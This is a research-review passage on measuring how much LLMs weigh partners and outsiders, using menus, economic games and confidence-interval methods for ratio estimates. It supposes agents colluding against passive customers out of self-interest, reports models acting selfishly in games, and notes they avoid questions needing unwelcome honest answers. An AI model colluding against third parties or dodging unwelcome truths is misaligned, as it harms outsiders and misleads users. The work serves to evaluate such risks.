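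The first author and the critic also disagreed about whether the original question already implied a trade-off. The first author argued that saying the people "would otherwise die" made the trade-off clear, and that adding those words had barely changed the results. The critic replied that the released analysis appeared to plot data from the version without those words. The critic also asked why stating the trade-off explicitly had reduced the rates so much if the model had already understood it, and the exchange ended without an answer.

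The original and reworded questions can legitimately have different answers, but the reworded one is a better test of the paper's claim that GPT-4o is willing to trade lives. In a trade, one group loses what the other gains. The reworded question states that loss, and it yields exchange rates much closer to one.

#### Reasoning

The first author also reported that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared this to the difference between fast and slow thinking in people, and accepted that the models don't have one utility function for all contexts. He said the result would be added to the paper, but the conference version doesn't include it, so the figures remain unpublished.

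If the result holds, a general increase in the scale κ can't explain it, because κ cancels in an exchange rate as it does in w. Reasoning would have to shrink the differences between groups relative to the effect of the numbers.

How much this matters depends on where people use the models. One commentator argued that any system that makes life-and-death decisions is likely to reason first, which would make the one-letter results mostly irrelevant. Another replied that in war and medicine, where time is short, users may prefer quick answers and refer difficult cases to a human.

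### Replications and related evidence

No peer-reviewed replication of the exchange rates from 2026 has been found, though one may exist. The rerun with the reworded question and the October 2025 analysis are both informal, and neither includes enough information to calculate an uncertainty interval for each rate.

*Framing Matters* (2026) is relevant to the dispute over wording, although it doesn't estimate exchange rates. It compares how often a model reverses its decision after a change of framing with how often it does so after a paraphrase that keeps the framing. The "value-tinted narration" framing reversed decisions about 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, and the "temporal slice" framing about 9 points more often. A more vivid narrative had no effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The pattern held in all six model families.

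Mazeika and colleagues tested whether answers were stable under paraphrase, but such stability does not rule out large framing effects. A model can give the same answer to many versions of one question and a quite different answer to another question that the researcher regards as equivalent.

### What carries over to the outsider weight

Like an exchange rate, the outsider weight w is a ratio, so its two terms must be on a common scale. Both ratios can become unreliable when the denominator is small. If β_out is 0.1, w is 0.2 when β_own is 0.5 but 2 when β_own is 0.05. A very large w may therefore mean only that the agent hardly responds to its own payoff, just as a very large exchange rate may mean that a model hardly responds to the number of lives.

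The errors usually grow more slowly for w because its formula has no exponential. With β_own fixed at 0.5, an error of 0.05 in β_out moves w from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3. Intervals for such ratios still need care when β_own is also uncertain.

The larger difference is that an exchange rate of this kind combines two curves, each fitted to separately estimated utilities, while the outsider weight comes from menus that state everyone's payoffs together. Each menu therefore shows the model whether one party gains at another's expense, and the researcher can estimate the trade-off directly from the choices, without assuming a logarithmic curve for each party.

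Varying the size of the loss, as in the test for a rule against causing harm, also helps to separate the weight a model gives a group from its response to a label such as "customers". Repeating the menus with "buyers" in place of "customers" would show whether the label affects the model's choices.

Researchers could estimate exchange rates between lives in the same way. Each option would state how many people from each group live and die, and the numbers would vary independently across menus. A logit model would then give a coefficient for each group's lives, and the ratio of the coefficients would be the exchange rate.

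## Whether fitted weights predict behaviour in other settings

An estimate of w is useful mainly if it helps to predict what an agent will do when it sets prices or negotiates. Rewording the question about saved lives, while still asking for A or B, cut GPT-4o's exchange rates by a factor of about four, and moving from such a question to a situation where the model has to act is a larger change. No published study appears to have tested whether w predicts behaviour in these situations, but several have tested this for related weights.

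### One utility function for menus and games

Abels and colleagues estimated the weights of three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) from two sources. One was a set of fifteen elicitation instruments, mostly established tests from economics and psychology, which contain 220 menus in all. The other was the models' play in three games. They used the same utility function for both:

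$$U = \frac{1}{10}\Big\{\theta_m\big[(1-a)X + aY\big] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E\Big\}.$$

X is the model's own total payoff, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on the environment, which is measured in separate units and doesn't add to anyone's earnings. The altruism share a is the fraction of the model's concern for money that goes to the partner. The model dislikes a gap between the two payoffs if θ_eq is positive and likes one if it is negative. The absolute values of θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env add up to one, which fixes the otherwise arbitrary scale.

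If θ_eq is zero, the partner weight v equals a/(1 − a), so a share of 0.5 means v = 1 and a share of 0.2 means v = 0.25. The environment is roughly in the outsider's position, since it bears the consequences but takes no part in the choice. The counterpart to w is θ_env/[θ_m(1 − a)], though this is a price per environmental unit, not per unit of someone's payoff.

Each game lasts one to five rounds. In each round, the model and a scripted partner each receive 10 tokens and simultaneously choose a number from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the partner's rule, such as always contributing 5 or copying the model's last move.

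- In the public goods game, every contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor, but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource game, the number is the effort spent on extracting from a shared stock. Crowding lowers the returns, and too much extraction destroys the stock.

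In some versions of the public goods game, contributions harm the environment. Cooperation then resembles collusion because it benefits the two players and harms a third party, although that third party is not a person.

### Low concern or poor planning

A low contribution may mean that the model cares little about its partner, or that it failed to think ahead. In a two-round public goods game, for example, each contributed token might return 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player, with the partner copying the agent's round 1 contribution in round 2. The agent loses 0.4 right away on each token it gives, but a token given in round 1 also brings back 0.8 in round 2. Ignoring inequality and the environment, agents who choose without error would contribute as follows.

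| Partner weight | Plans ahead | Considers only the current round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v = 0 | 10, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| v = 0.4 | 10, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| v = 0.6 | 10, then 10 | 10, then 10 |

A selfish agent that plans ahead gives 10 tokens, while a short-sighted agent with v = 0.4 gives none, so judging concern by contributions would rank the two in the wrong order. Assuming perfect planning would be even worse, because a contribution of zero in round 1 would then imply v below −1.

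Other versions of the game can separate the explanations. In a one-round game, an agent has no later rounds to plan for. If a token returns 0.7 to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner, an agent with v = 0.4 contributes and a selfish one doesn't. Adding rounds then shows whether the agent looks ahead. Abels and colleagues drew 500 random scenarios per game, varying the number of rounds, the initial payoff gap, the returns, the environmental stakes and the partner's rule. Each model played 100 of the scenarios ten times each and the other 400 once.

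#### The choice rule

The model of behaviour first gives every possible action two values. The full-plan value is the change in utility this round plus the best achievable value of the remaining rounds, which a discount factor can shrink. The one-step value counts only this round. Each set of values then goes through the softmax formula, with a precision parameter that plays the role of κ/τ and a bonus for repeating the previous action (or a penalty, if the agent tends to switch). With ω as the probability of one-step planning and λ as the lapse rate, the probability of action x is

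$$P(x) = (1-\lambda)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{full}(x)+\omega\,p_{one}(x)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{11}.$$

The last term spreads lapses evenly over the eleven actions. The elicitation instruments are one-shot menus, which involve no planning or repetition, so the model fitted to them includes only precision and lapses.

Abels and colleagues estimate the preferences and the behavioural parameters together. They combine the likelihood of the observed decisions with a prior to get a posterior distribution over combinations of parameters. The plausible range for the altruism share therefore allows for both good and bad planning, instead of depending on one assumption about planning. The priors favour foresight and precise choices, so when low concern and poor planning explain the data equally well, the estimates tend towards low concern.

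Predictions were better when the researchers fitted both the models' preferences and their behaviour. In the runs where prompts told the models what to value, fixing the preferences at the instructed values and fitting only the behaviour made predictions of held-out scenarios worse in every game. Fitting the preferences but assuming full planning and almost no randomness also generally made predictions worse. This second comparison changes planning and randomness at once, so it doesn't show how much planning matters on its own.

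### Equal weight on menus, almost none in games

Without any instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and the other party's payoffs roughly equally in the elicitation instruments. In all three games, however, their estimated altruism share was close to zero. In this report's notation, v fell from about 1 to about 0. The estimated weight on inequality was near zero in both settings.

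The weight on the environment also fell, from high in the elicitation instruments to near zero in the common-pool game for every model. In the public goods game, it was near zero for Muse and Qwen and somewhat higher for Gemma. All three models gave the environment more weight in the collective-risk dilemma than in the common-pool game, but less than in the instruments.

Poor planning alone can't explain the gap. Abels and colleagues used the parameters fitted to the instruments to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more and left their partners much less than predicted.

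The public goods game gives the clearest evidence about v because helping the partner there lowers the model's own payoff, at least in the last round. In the other two games, acting out of self-interest often helps the partner too. Contributing enough to avert a collective loss protects both players, and extracting less reduces crowding for both, so the partner can do well even if the model gives it no weight.

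These results are a reason for caution about the partner weights near 1 that Perrault and Wilder estimated for Claude Fable 5.1, because those weights also came from menus. Fable might behave the same way in a game, but its menu choices don't establish that.

### How well the fits recover instructed weights

To check the method, the researchers wrote 24 persona profiles, prompts that tell the model what to care about. One tells it to care only about its own material outcome, another to give equal consideration to itself and others, and another to want the largest possible gap between its outcome and theirs. The researchers assigned target weights to every profile except one that tells the model to care about none of the outcomes. Average estimates at the extremes were mostly close to the targets.

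| Instructed weight | Target | Games | Elicitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruism share | 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Altruism share | 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Inequality (negative = likes gaps) | −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| Inequality | 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Material payoffs | 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
| Environment | 0 | 0.029 | 0.209 |

The same method detects altruism when models are prompted to be altruistic, so the near-zero altruism in the games without instructions is not caused by a flaw that makes every model look selfish. An altruism share of 0.052 corresponds to v = 0.05, and a share of 0.929 to v = 13.

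Intermediate weights are harder to recover than extreme ones. When the target weight on material payoffs was 1/3 or 1/2, the average estimates in the games were 0.47 and 0.48 respectively, so the fits barely distinguished the two targets. However, these averages mix profiles that differ in other ways. The difficulty matters because a realistic outsider weight is more likely to be intermediate than extreme.

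Some of the misses may come from translating the profiles' wording into target weights. One profile tells the model to care about its own and others' payoffs equally, but to give the environment "particularly strong consideration". The profile's target puts half the weight on the environment and half on material payoffs. A model that took the wording literally could reasonably give the environment more than half.

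The same instruction can also have different effects in different games. When models were prompted to care only about the environment, their average estimated weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.879 in the public goods game, but 0.423 in the common-pool game. The estimate from the instruments was 0.945. Someone who used only the common-pool game would have concluded that the models largely failed to follow the instruction.

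### Transfer from one game to another

Abels and colleagues used the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. They compared these predictions with the choices of an agent that perfectly maximises the instructed preferences. The transferred parameters predicted the actual choice more often than this benchmark in most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. They did slightly worse than the benchmark for Qwen on transfers to the common-pool game, and for Muse on the transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best, perhaps because that game shares an immediate cost of contributing with the public goods game and the avoidance of a collective harm with the common-pool game.

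The estimated weights also agreed across games. For the environment and material payoffs, estimates from one game generally correlated more strongly with estimates from another game than with those from the instruments. For altruism, the two correlations were about equally strong in Gemma and Qwen.

This is evidence that something carries over, but the benchmark is easy to beat. A perfect maximiser gives almost no probability to any action except the best one, so it predicts badly when the AI model errs. The transferred parameters cover precision, planning and lapses as well as preferences, so part of the success may come from capturing how erratic a model is. The test also averages over personas with very different instructions, and we would expect a model told to be selfish to act selfishly in two games. For an uninstructed agent, the more relevant evidence is that its altruism share was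 close to zero in all three games.

### Preferred outcomes as rewards

A preference could also influence behaviour by motivating effort. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The first three kinds of outcome had the form "1000 people from a named country are saved from terminal illness". All 28 fits predicted held-out choices with more than 85% accuracy, averaging 94.4%.

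The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges, who did not see the promised outcome, compared the two texts in both orders.

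If the utilities motivated the models, texts written for preferred outcomes should have won more often than the others. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for these texts. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, so any effect on quality is smaller than the win rate implies.

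Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations:

- The judges could detect differences in quality. An explicit appeal for maximum effort won 76.8% of comparisons, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%.
- The models had room to improve. Texts written for preferred outcomes did no better than texts from the ordinary prompt that the appeal for effort had easily beaten.
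- Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger effects, and turning reasoning on for the essays didn't help.

However, an appeal for effort is an instruction, and a model can follow instructions without being motivated by rewards. The condition in which success would fund something harmful is a closer comparison. Texts written in that condition won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no promised outcome, even after the researchers removed refusals, so the models did react to a consequence in the prompt. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid those harmful causes, so the reaction looks more like a rule against assisting harm than a weight on outcomes.

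Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes have incentive value. Their experiment supports this for writing quality under these prompts. It is weaker evidence about other behaviour, because the promised outcome depended on winning a contest and a model might doubt that extra polish would change the result. A professional translator might also work equally carefully for two charities but donate to only one. Similarly, Zhou and Ackerman report that an earlier study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

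*Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, reports that how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Persistence and writing quality are different measures of effort, so the two findings could both be right, but it is unsafe to assume that preferences never affect work.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Most menus have no consequences for the AI model that answers them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tried to add consequences by having 20 AI models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then perform the one they chose. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a term for position.

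In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. At similar output lengths, they generally chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This difference grew with capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned and 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, though chance could explain the second figure (p = 0.10).

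In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that they would reject such a question about 86% of the time in favour of an otherwise similar one without this feature.

The strongest preference was for questions built from the models' own free writing. The researchers let models write about anything, had a language model invent a question that might elicit each text, and mixed 20 of these questions with 180 real ones. Almost every model preferred the invented questions to every other kind, so the models' free writing predicted their choices from a menu. However, a language model wrote the invented questions and humans wrote the real ones, so the models might have been responding to the style of the text, even though the prompt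 for the invented questions asked for casual, messy ones.

What models do when free to choose depends on the setting. When they could only write, an AI annotator labelled 84% of their essays "contemplative", and memory was the most common theme. When they had a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualisations, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Position bias also differed between settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option when choosing between questions but the first when choosing between professional tasks.

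The choice is consequential in the sense that the model then has to perform the task it chose. The experiment is partly meant to find out whether that matters to the model. Wang and colleagues did not ask about the same pairs hypothetically, so their results can't show whether having to do the work changes the choice. For the professional tasks, they cut the work off after 300 tokens, although the models didn't know this when they chose.

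These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's, because a model can reliably tend to pick one task over another without working harder for a preferred reward. Choices matter more than effort for the outsider weight, because colluding is a choice. But in a real deal that choice is usually part of a longer task, and in that respect it is more like the games than the menus.

### Two readings of the gap

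One reading is that the model has no stable, general level of concern for others, and each prompt brings out a different pattern of answers. This would explain why v falls from about 1 to about 0 and why a persona prompt easily moves the altruism share from one extreme to the other. But without instructions, the altruism results from the three games differ less from one another than from the menu results, which we wouldn't expect if each prompt produced a new weight.

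The other reading is that the settings present the model with different choices. The recipient in the elicitation menus is passive and gets only what the model allocates. The partner in the games has its own tokens, makes its own choices and may punish or exploit the model. Many people would give to the first and compete with the second without being inconsistent. The environmental outcomes also differ. In the instruments, tokens go to an environmental charity or retire emission permits, whereas in the games the outcome is a number of experimental units. A model could value retiring emission permits and reasonably care little about those units.

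This reading explains the pattern better, but it can explain any discrepancy after the fact, because two settings always differ in some way. Researchers can test it by changing one feature at a time. In a one-round public goods game with returns of 0.6 and 0.8 and a partner who contributes 5, the agent chooses from eleven pairs of payoffs, ranging from 14 for itself and 8 for its partner if it gives nothing to 10 and 16 if it gives everything. A researcher could present the same pairs as a menu with a passive recipient. If the model chose 10 and 16 from the menu but gave nothing in the game, the difference would have to come from the description of the situation, not the payoffs. The researcher could then add the partner's endowment, its freedom to act and the word "contribution" one by one to see which lowers v.

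Abels and colleagues didn't run this comparison. They used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so wording could explain part of the gap. They also note that fitting preferences and decision-making jointly doesn't guarantee a unique separation of the two, and that the partners' rules were always known. With an unpredictable partner, a model's wrong beliefs about what the partner will do could look like low concern.

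### What each reading implies for w

If the weight isn't a stable trait, a w measured in one game describes the answers in that game and supports predictions only for very similar prompts. More menus of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no more informative about a negotiation. If the settings pose different questions, w can carry over to settings that share the features that matter, such as who the outsider is, whether the partner is active and whether the agent sees itself as a competitor, but the estimate then needs a description of those features.

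Collusion depends on both weights, so the error in predicting it depends on which one changes. Suppose menus give v = 1 and w = 0.8, and β_own is 0.5 in every setting.

| What changes in the new setting | v | w | Value of colluding | Colludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 31% |
| Only the partner weight falls | 0 | 0.8 | −5.6 | 6% |
| Only the outsider weight falls | 1 | 0 | +8 | 98% |
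| Both fall | 0 | 0 | +4 | 88% |

The last row seems to deserve attention because the weights on the partner and on the environment both fell in the games. If w fell in the same way, an agent that looked considerate on menus could collude most of the time out of self-interest. The evidence can't establish that w would fall, because it comes from three models of about 30 billion parameters and an environment that isn't a person. But it makes menus alone a poor basis for declaring an agent safe to negotiate on other people's behalf.

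A direct test would estimate v and w from menus, use them to predict the agent's choices in a pricing game with customers who can't act, and compare the predictions with its actual choices. The last round is the best place to start, because neither planning nor the hope of future cooperation can explain what the agent does in it.

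## Confidence intervals for an estimated weight

To tell whether w differs between a set of menus and a pricing game, a researcher needs to know the sampling error of each estimate, which is how much it would vary if the same model answered the same prompts again. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the experiment with the same prompts, produces intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. Uncertainty about the choice of prompts requires other methods, such as resampling whole prompts.

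Suppose a logit fit gives β_own = 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10 and β_out = 0.10 with a standard error of 0.06, and the errors in the two coefficients are uncorrelated. The estimated weight w is then 0.10/0.50 = 0.20.

Dividing by β_own makes the error in w asymmetric. If the true β_own is 0.30, two standard errors below its estimate, then w is 0.33, which is 0.13 above the estimated w of 0.20. If the true β_own is 0.70, two standard errors above its estimate, then w is 0.14, which is only 0.06 below the estimated w.

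If the standard error of β_own is raised to 0.30, β_own is 0.20 and w is 0.50 at one standard error below the estimate. At two standard errors below, β_own is −0.10 and w is −1. Between those two points, w grows without limit as β_own falls toward zero, then becomes a huge negative number once β_own drops just below zero.

### The delta method

The usual interval treats w as if it were a straight-line function of the coefficients near their estimates. A small error in β_out moves w by that error divided by β_own, and a small error in β_own moves it by −w times the error, again divided by β_own. Adding up the variances gives

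$$SE(w) = \frac{\sqrt{SE_{out}^2 + w^2\,SE_{own}^2 - 2w\,\mathrm{Cov}}}{\beta_{own}},$$

where Cov is the covariance of the two estimates. In the example this is √(0.0036 + 0.0004)/0.5 = 0.126, and 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.20 give an interval from −0.05 to 0.45.

The covariance is zero in this example, but it often matters a lot. On the two menus used earlier, where the agent gains 4 and the outsider loses 12 or 4, the errors in β_own and β_out have a correlation of 0.91 because both coefficients depend on the same two choice rates. With 100 answers per menu, the standard error of w is 0.05, but ignoring the covariance would give 0.10.

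The delta interval is always symmetric and finite, although the error it describes may be asymmetric or unbounded. Most of the literature on intervals for ratios of logit coefficients concerns willingness to pay, which is economists' version of the same ratio, an attribute's coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. In a correction to his 2020 article on willingness to pay, Whitehead counted his symmetric delta intervals among his mistakes.

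Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, argue that the standard error of such a ratio is undefined because a normal distribution for the denominator always puts some probability near zero. Daly, Hess and Ortúzar (2023), in *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models*, reply that maximum likelihood estimates are only asymptotically normal, meaning that their distribution approaches a normal one as the sample grows. A ratio of such estimates is also asymptotically normal, so the delta formula gives its correct asymptotic standard error. Estimating the ratio directly as a parameter of the model gives the same standard error.

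The reply is convincing about the standard error but not about the interval. Daly and colleagues themselves say that maximum likelihood theory doesn't determine what happens further from the estimate, where the confidence limits lie. How much this matters depends on how many standard errors β_own is from zero. Carson and Czajkowski cite a rule from the statistician Finney that the delta method is adequate only if that number is above 8.75. In the example it is 5, so the researcher would need about three times as many answers to meet the rule.

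### Fieller's method

Fieller's approach avoids the division. Take a trial value r for the weight. If w really equals r, then β_out − rβ_own is zero, and its estimate should be within about 1.96 standard errors of zero. The confidence set contains every r that passes this test:

$$\frac{(\beta_{out}-r\beta_{own})^2}{SE_{out}^2 + r^2 SE_{own}^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{Cov}} \le 1.96^2.$$

Multiplying out turns this into a quadratic inequality in r. With the numbers of the example it is

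$$0.2116\,r^2 - 0.1\,r - 0.0038 \le 0,$$

which holds for r between −0.04 and 0.51. The interval extends 0.31 above the estimate and 0.24 below it, as the lopsided errors would lead us to expect. If the coefficient estimates are normally distributed, the set has exactly the stated coverage.

When the standard error of β_own rises to 0.30, the delta method still gives a finite interval, −0.13 to 0.53, but Fieller's set becomes unbounded. The coefficient of r² is now 0.25 − 3.84 × 0.09, which is negative, so the inequality holds outside the two roots instead of between them. The set contains everything below about −1.0 and everything above about −0.04.

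The unbounded interval is correct, even though it looks like a malfunction. Suppose the true β_own is 0.01 and β_out is 0.10, so that w is 10. An estimated β_own of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.30 would then be 1.63 standard errors too high, which isn't enough to rule this case out. The same is true for w = 1,000, with a β_own of 0.0001. As r grows, Fieller's test approaches a test of whether β_own is zero, and the estimated β_own is only 1.67 standard errors from zero. The data don't establish that the model responds to its own payoff at all, so they can't limit how many units of that payoff it would give up for an outsider.

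von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a picture that makes the possible shapes easier to see. Plot β_own on the horizontal axis and β_out on the vertical, and draw an ellipse around the estimates, 1.96 standard errors wide in each direction. A weight is the slope of a line through the origin, and Fieller's set contains the slopes of all the lines that touch the ellipse.

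- If the ellipse lies clear of the vertical axis, the slopes form an ordinary interval.
- If it crosses the vertical axis but doesn't contain the origin, very steep lines in both directions touch it, and the set is unbounded at both ends with a gap in the middle.
- If it contains the origin, every line touches it and the set is the whole real line. This would happen in the example if the standard error of β_out were 0.10 as well as that of β_own being 0.30.

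Many researchers avoid Fieller's method because sets like these seem absurd. But von Luxburg and Franz cite a result, by Gleser and Hwang among others, that any method that always produces a bounded interval for a ratio may cover the true value far less often than it claims. When the data are weak, a bounded interval from such a method therefore has no general guarantee of 95% coverage.

With language models, this problem is usually easy to fix by collecting more answers. Four times as many answers would halve both standard errors. If the estimates stayed the same, Fieller's set would shrink to an interval from 0.07 to 0.54.

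### Simulating the coefficients

Krinsky and Robb (1986), in *Approximating the Statistical Properties of Elasticities*, proposed finding the interval by simulation. A computer draws thousands of pairs of coefficients from a normal distribution with the estimated means, variances and covariance, then calculates the ratio for each pair. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios are the limits of the 95% interval. Krinsky and Robb (1990) later published a correction to the article, so it is better not to rely on its report that the delta method often understated standard deviations by a factor of ten.

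In the example, the simulated limits are −0.04 and 0.51, the same as Fieller's. Both methods solve the same equation as long as β_own is positive in every draw, because the ratio is then below r exactly when β_out − rβ_own is below zero. With a standard error of 0.10, β_own is negative in about 3 draws out of 10 million.

With a standard error of 0.30, the denominator is negative in nearly 5% of draws, and the methods give different intervals. The simulated percentiles are about −0.92 and 1.68. That interval includes nearly all the weights between −1.0 and −0.04, which Fieller's test rejects, and excludes all the large positive weights, which the test can't reject. It does at least look wide, unlike the delta interval.

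Percentiles are the only safe summary of such draws. Carson and Czajkowski simulated the ratio of two normal variables, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.51. The standard deviation of the ratio was 0.82 with 100 draws, 24 with 1,000 and nearly 13,000 with 100 million, because a denominator close to zero is more likely to turn up in a longer run. The median stayed at 0.97 from 1,000 draws onwards.

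### The bootstrap

The bootstrap gives an interval without assuming that the coefficient estimates are normally distributed. For a fixed set of menus, the researcher resamples the answers to each menu with replacement, keeping the number of answers per menu the same. The researcher then refits the logit and records w. After a few thousand rounds, percentiles of the recorded values give the interval's endpoints. In some resamples, the answers to each menu may all be the same, which brings back perfect separation.

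A bootstrap of w itself also can't produce an unbounded set, so von Luxburg and Franz reject it for weak denominators. A better version bootstraps the test statistic in Fieller's inequality, uses the resulting critical value in place of 1.96 and solves the quadratic as before. They also justify a simpler but cruder method, which finds a separate interval for each coefficient and divides one by the other. If both are 97.5% intervals, the interval for the ratio has at least 95% coverage. In the example, this interval is much wider, running from −0.13 to 0.85.

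Researchers who study language models can often repeat the whole experiment instead of resampling. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) ran its questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and estimated willingness to pay separately from each run. The spread between runs, which measures the sampling error of a single run, differed widely between models. Pooling ten independent runs should give a standard error about a third of a single run's, provided that each run is informative enough for the ratio to be stable. Ten runs are too few to locate the 2.5th percentile, but they are enough to check whether a formula's standard error is roughly right.

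### The profile likelihood

The profile likelihood works directly with the answers. With w and v as parameters, the log-odds of colluding on menu i are

$$\beta_{own}\,(a_i + v\,b_i + w\,c_i).$$

The researcher fixes w at a trial value, finds the β_own and v that fit best, and notes how far the log-likelihood falls below its overall maximum. The interval contains every w for which the fall is at most 1.92, which is half of 1.96².

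If the log-likelihood is a quadratic function of the coefficients, the profile-likelihood method gives exactly Fieller's set, even when that set is unbounded. Logit log-likelihoods are only roughly quadratic, but the profile method uses the log-likelihood itself, not a quadratic approximation. It also works when the answers separate perfectly. The other formulas fail in that case because they need finite coefficient estimates, but the profile method can still rule out weights that fit the answers badly.

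| Method | Standard error of β_own 0.10 | Standard error of β_own 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delta | −0.05 to 0.45 | −0.13 to 0.53 |
| Fieller, or profile likelihood if quadratic | −0.04 to 0.51 | below −1.0 or above −0.04 |
| Simulated coefficients | −0.04 to 0.51 | −0.92 to 1.68 |

*A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay* (Hole, 2007) compared the delta, Fieller, Krinsky–Robb and bootstrap methods on simulated data. All four were reasonably accurate and gave similar results in most scenarios. The delta method was the most accurate on well-conditioned data, while the bootstrap worked better with noisy data or a misspecified model.

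That seems to contradict the table, but Carson and Czajkowski note that most simulation studies, including Hole's, used a highly significant coefficient as the denominator. Hole's results are therefore good evidence that the choice of method matters little when β_own is many standard errors from zero, but weak evidence about the right-hand column. Fieller's set takes no more effort to compute than the delta interval, so it is the better default.

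### Priors and bounds

A Bayesian analysis reports a range that contains w with 95% probability, given the data and the prior. To model how tastes vary between people, Train and Weeks (2005), in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to-Pay Space*, compared putting distributions on the coefficients with putting them on the ratio. Distributions on the coefficients fitted the data better but implied less reasonable ranges of willingness to pay. Scarpa, Thiene and Train (2006), in *Utility in WTP space*, found that for trips to the Alps, distributions on the ratio fitted better and also implied more reasonable ranges, so which version fits better depends on the data.

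For one model and one fixed set of prompts, rewriting the equation in terms of w doesn't change the likelihood. It only lets the researcher state a prior about w directly.

A 95% range for w requires a prior that isn't flat over every possible w. Averaged over a flat prior for β_own, the likelihood of w falls only in proportion to 1/w at large values, which is too slow for the total probability to be finite. The table shows the 95% ranges for two normal priors on w centred on zero, with a flat prior over positive values of β_own.

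| Standard deviation of the prior on w | Standard error of β_own 0.10 | Standard error of β_own 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.04 to 0.53 | −0.11 to 1.4 |
| 10 | −0.04 to 0.55 | −0.17 to 11 |

The prior hardly affects a Bayesian range for w when the data are precise, but it mostly determines the upper limit when they are imprecise. Fieller's set has no upper limit in that case, which is a useful warning sign. Anyone who reports a Bayesian range for w should therefore repeat the calculation with a much wider prior.

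Bounds on the parameters also act as priors. Restricting w to values between 0 and 1 guarantees a reasonable-looking range even when the data contain little information, and it rules out spite towards outsiders by assumption. A restriction on β_own is easier to justify if separate menus have shown that the model prefers more of its own payoff to less. In the example with the larger standard error, assuming that β_own is positive removes the part of Fieller's set below −1.0, but it doesn't create an upper limit, because β_own can still be arbitrarily close to zero.

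Carson and Czajkowski get a finite interval by writing the denominator as the exponential of another parameter and treating that parameter's estimate as normal. In the example, this puts β_own between 0.15 and 1.6, and simulation then puts w between about −0.03 and 0.8. But the lower limit on β_own comes from assuming that the logarithm is normal, since the unrestricted fit can't rule out zero. Daly and colleagues also object that the exponential hides coefficients with the wrong sign, which are a useful warning of bad data or a bad statistical model. A negative β_own, for instance, might mean that the AI model misread the payoffs or didn't want the credits on offer.

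### Ratios with no finite mean

The coefficients may also vary, for instance between chains of reasoning, and a researcher may want the average w over that variation. Unlike sampling error, this variation doesn't shrink as more answers are collected. Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, show that the average may not exist. A ratio has a finite mean only if the probability density of its denominator falls fast enough as the denominator approaches zero. A normal distribution doesn't meet this condition, even when cut off at zero, because too much probability remains just to one side. A lognormal distribution does meet it.

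Simulation can hide the problem. One of their examples has a cost coefficient with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the same figures, apart from the sign, as β_own with the larger standard error. They simulated the value of travel time ten times, with 10 million draws each time. The ten simulated means averaged 1.88 with a standard deviation of 6.57, so a single run could have given almost any modest number. When they dropped the most extreme 1% of draws, the mean settled at 7.24, but the true mean was still undefined. The variance then depended on how many draws they dropped, falling from 1,955 with 1% removed to 171 with 10% removed.

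The percentiles barely changed between runs. If w varies within a model, its median, or the share of answers with w below some threshold, is safer to report than its mean.

### Testing whether w is zero

If β_own is positive, w is zero exactly when β_out is zero, so we can test whether w is zero using only β_out and its standard error. In the example, β_out is 1.67 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.10. The result is the same whether the standard error of β_own is 0.10 or 0.30. Fieller's method gives the same result because its inequality at r = 0 depends only on β_out and its standard error.

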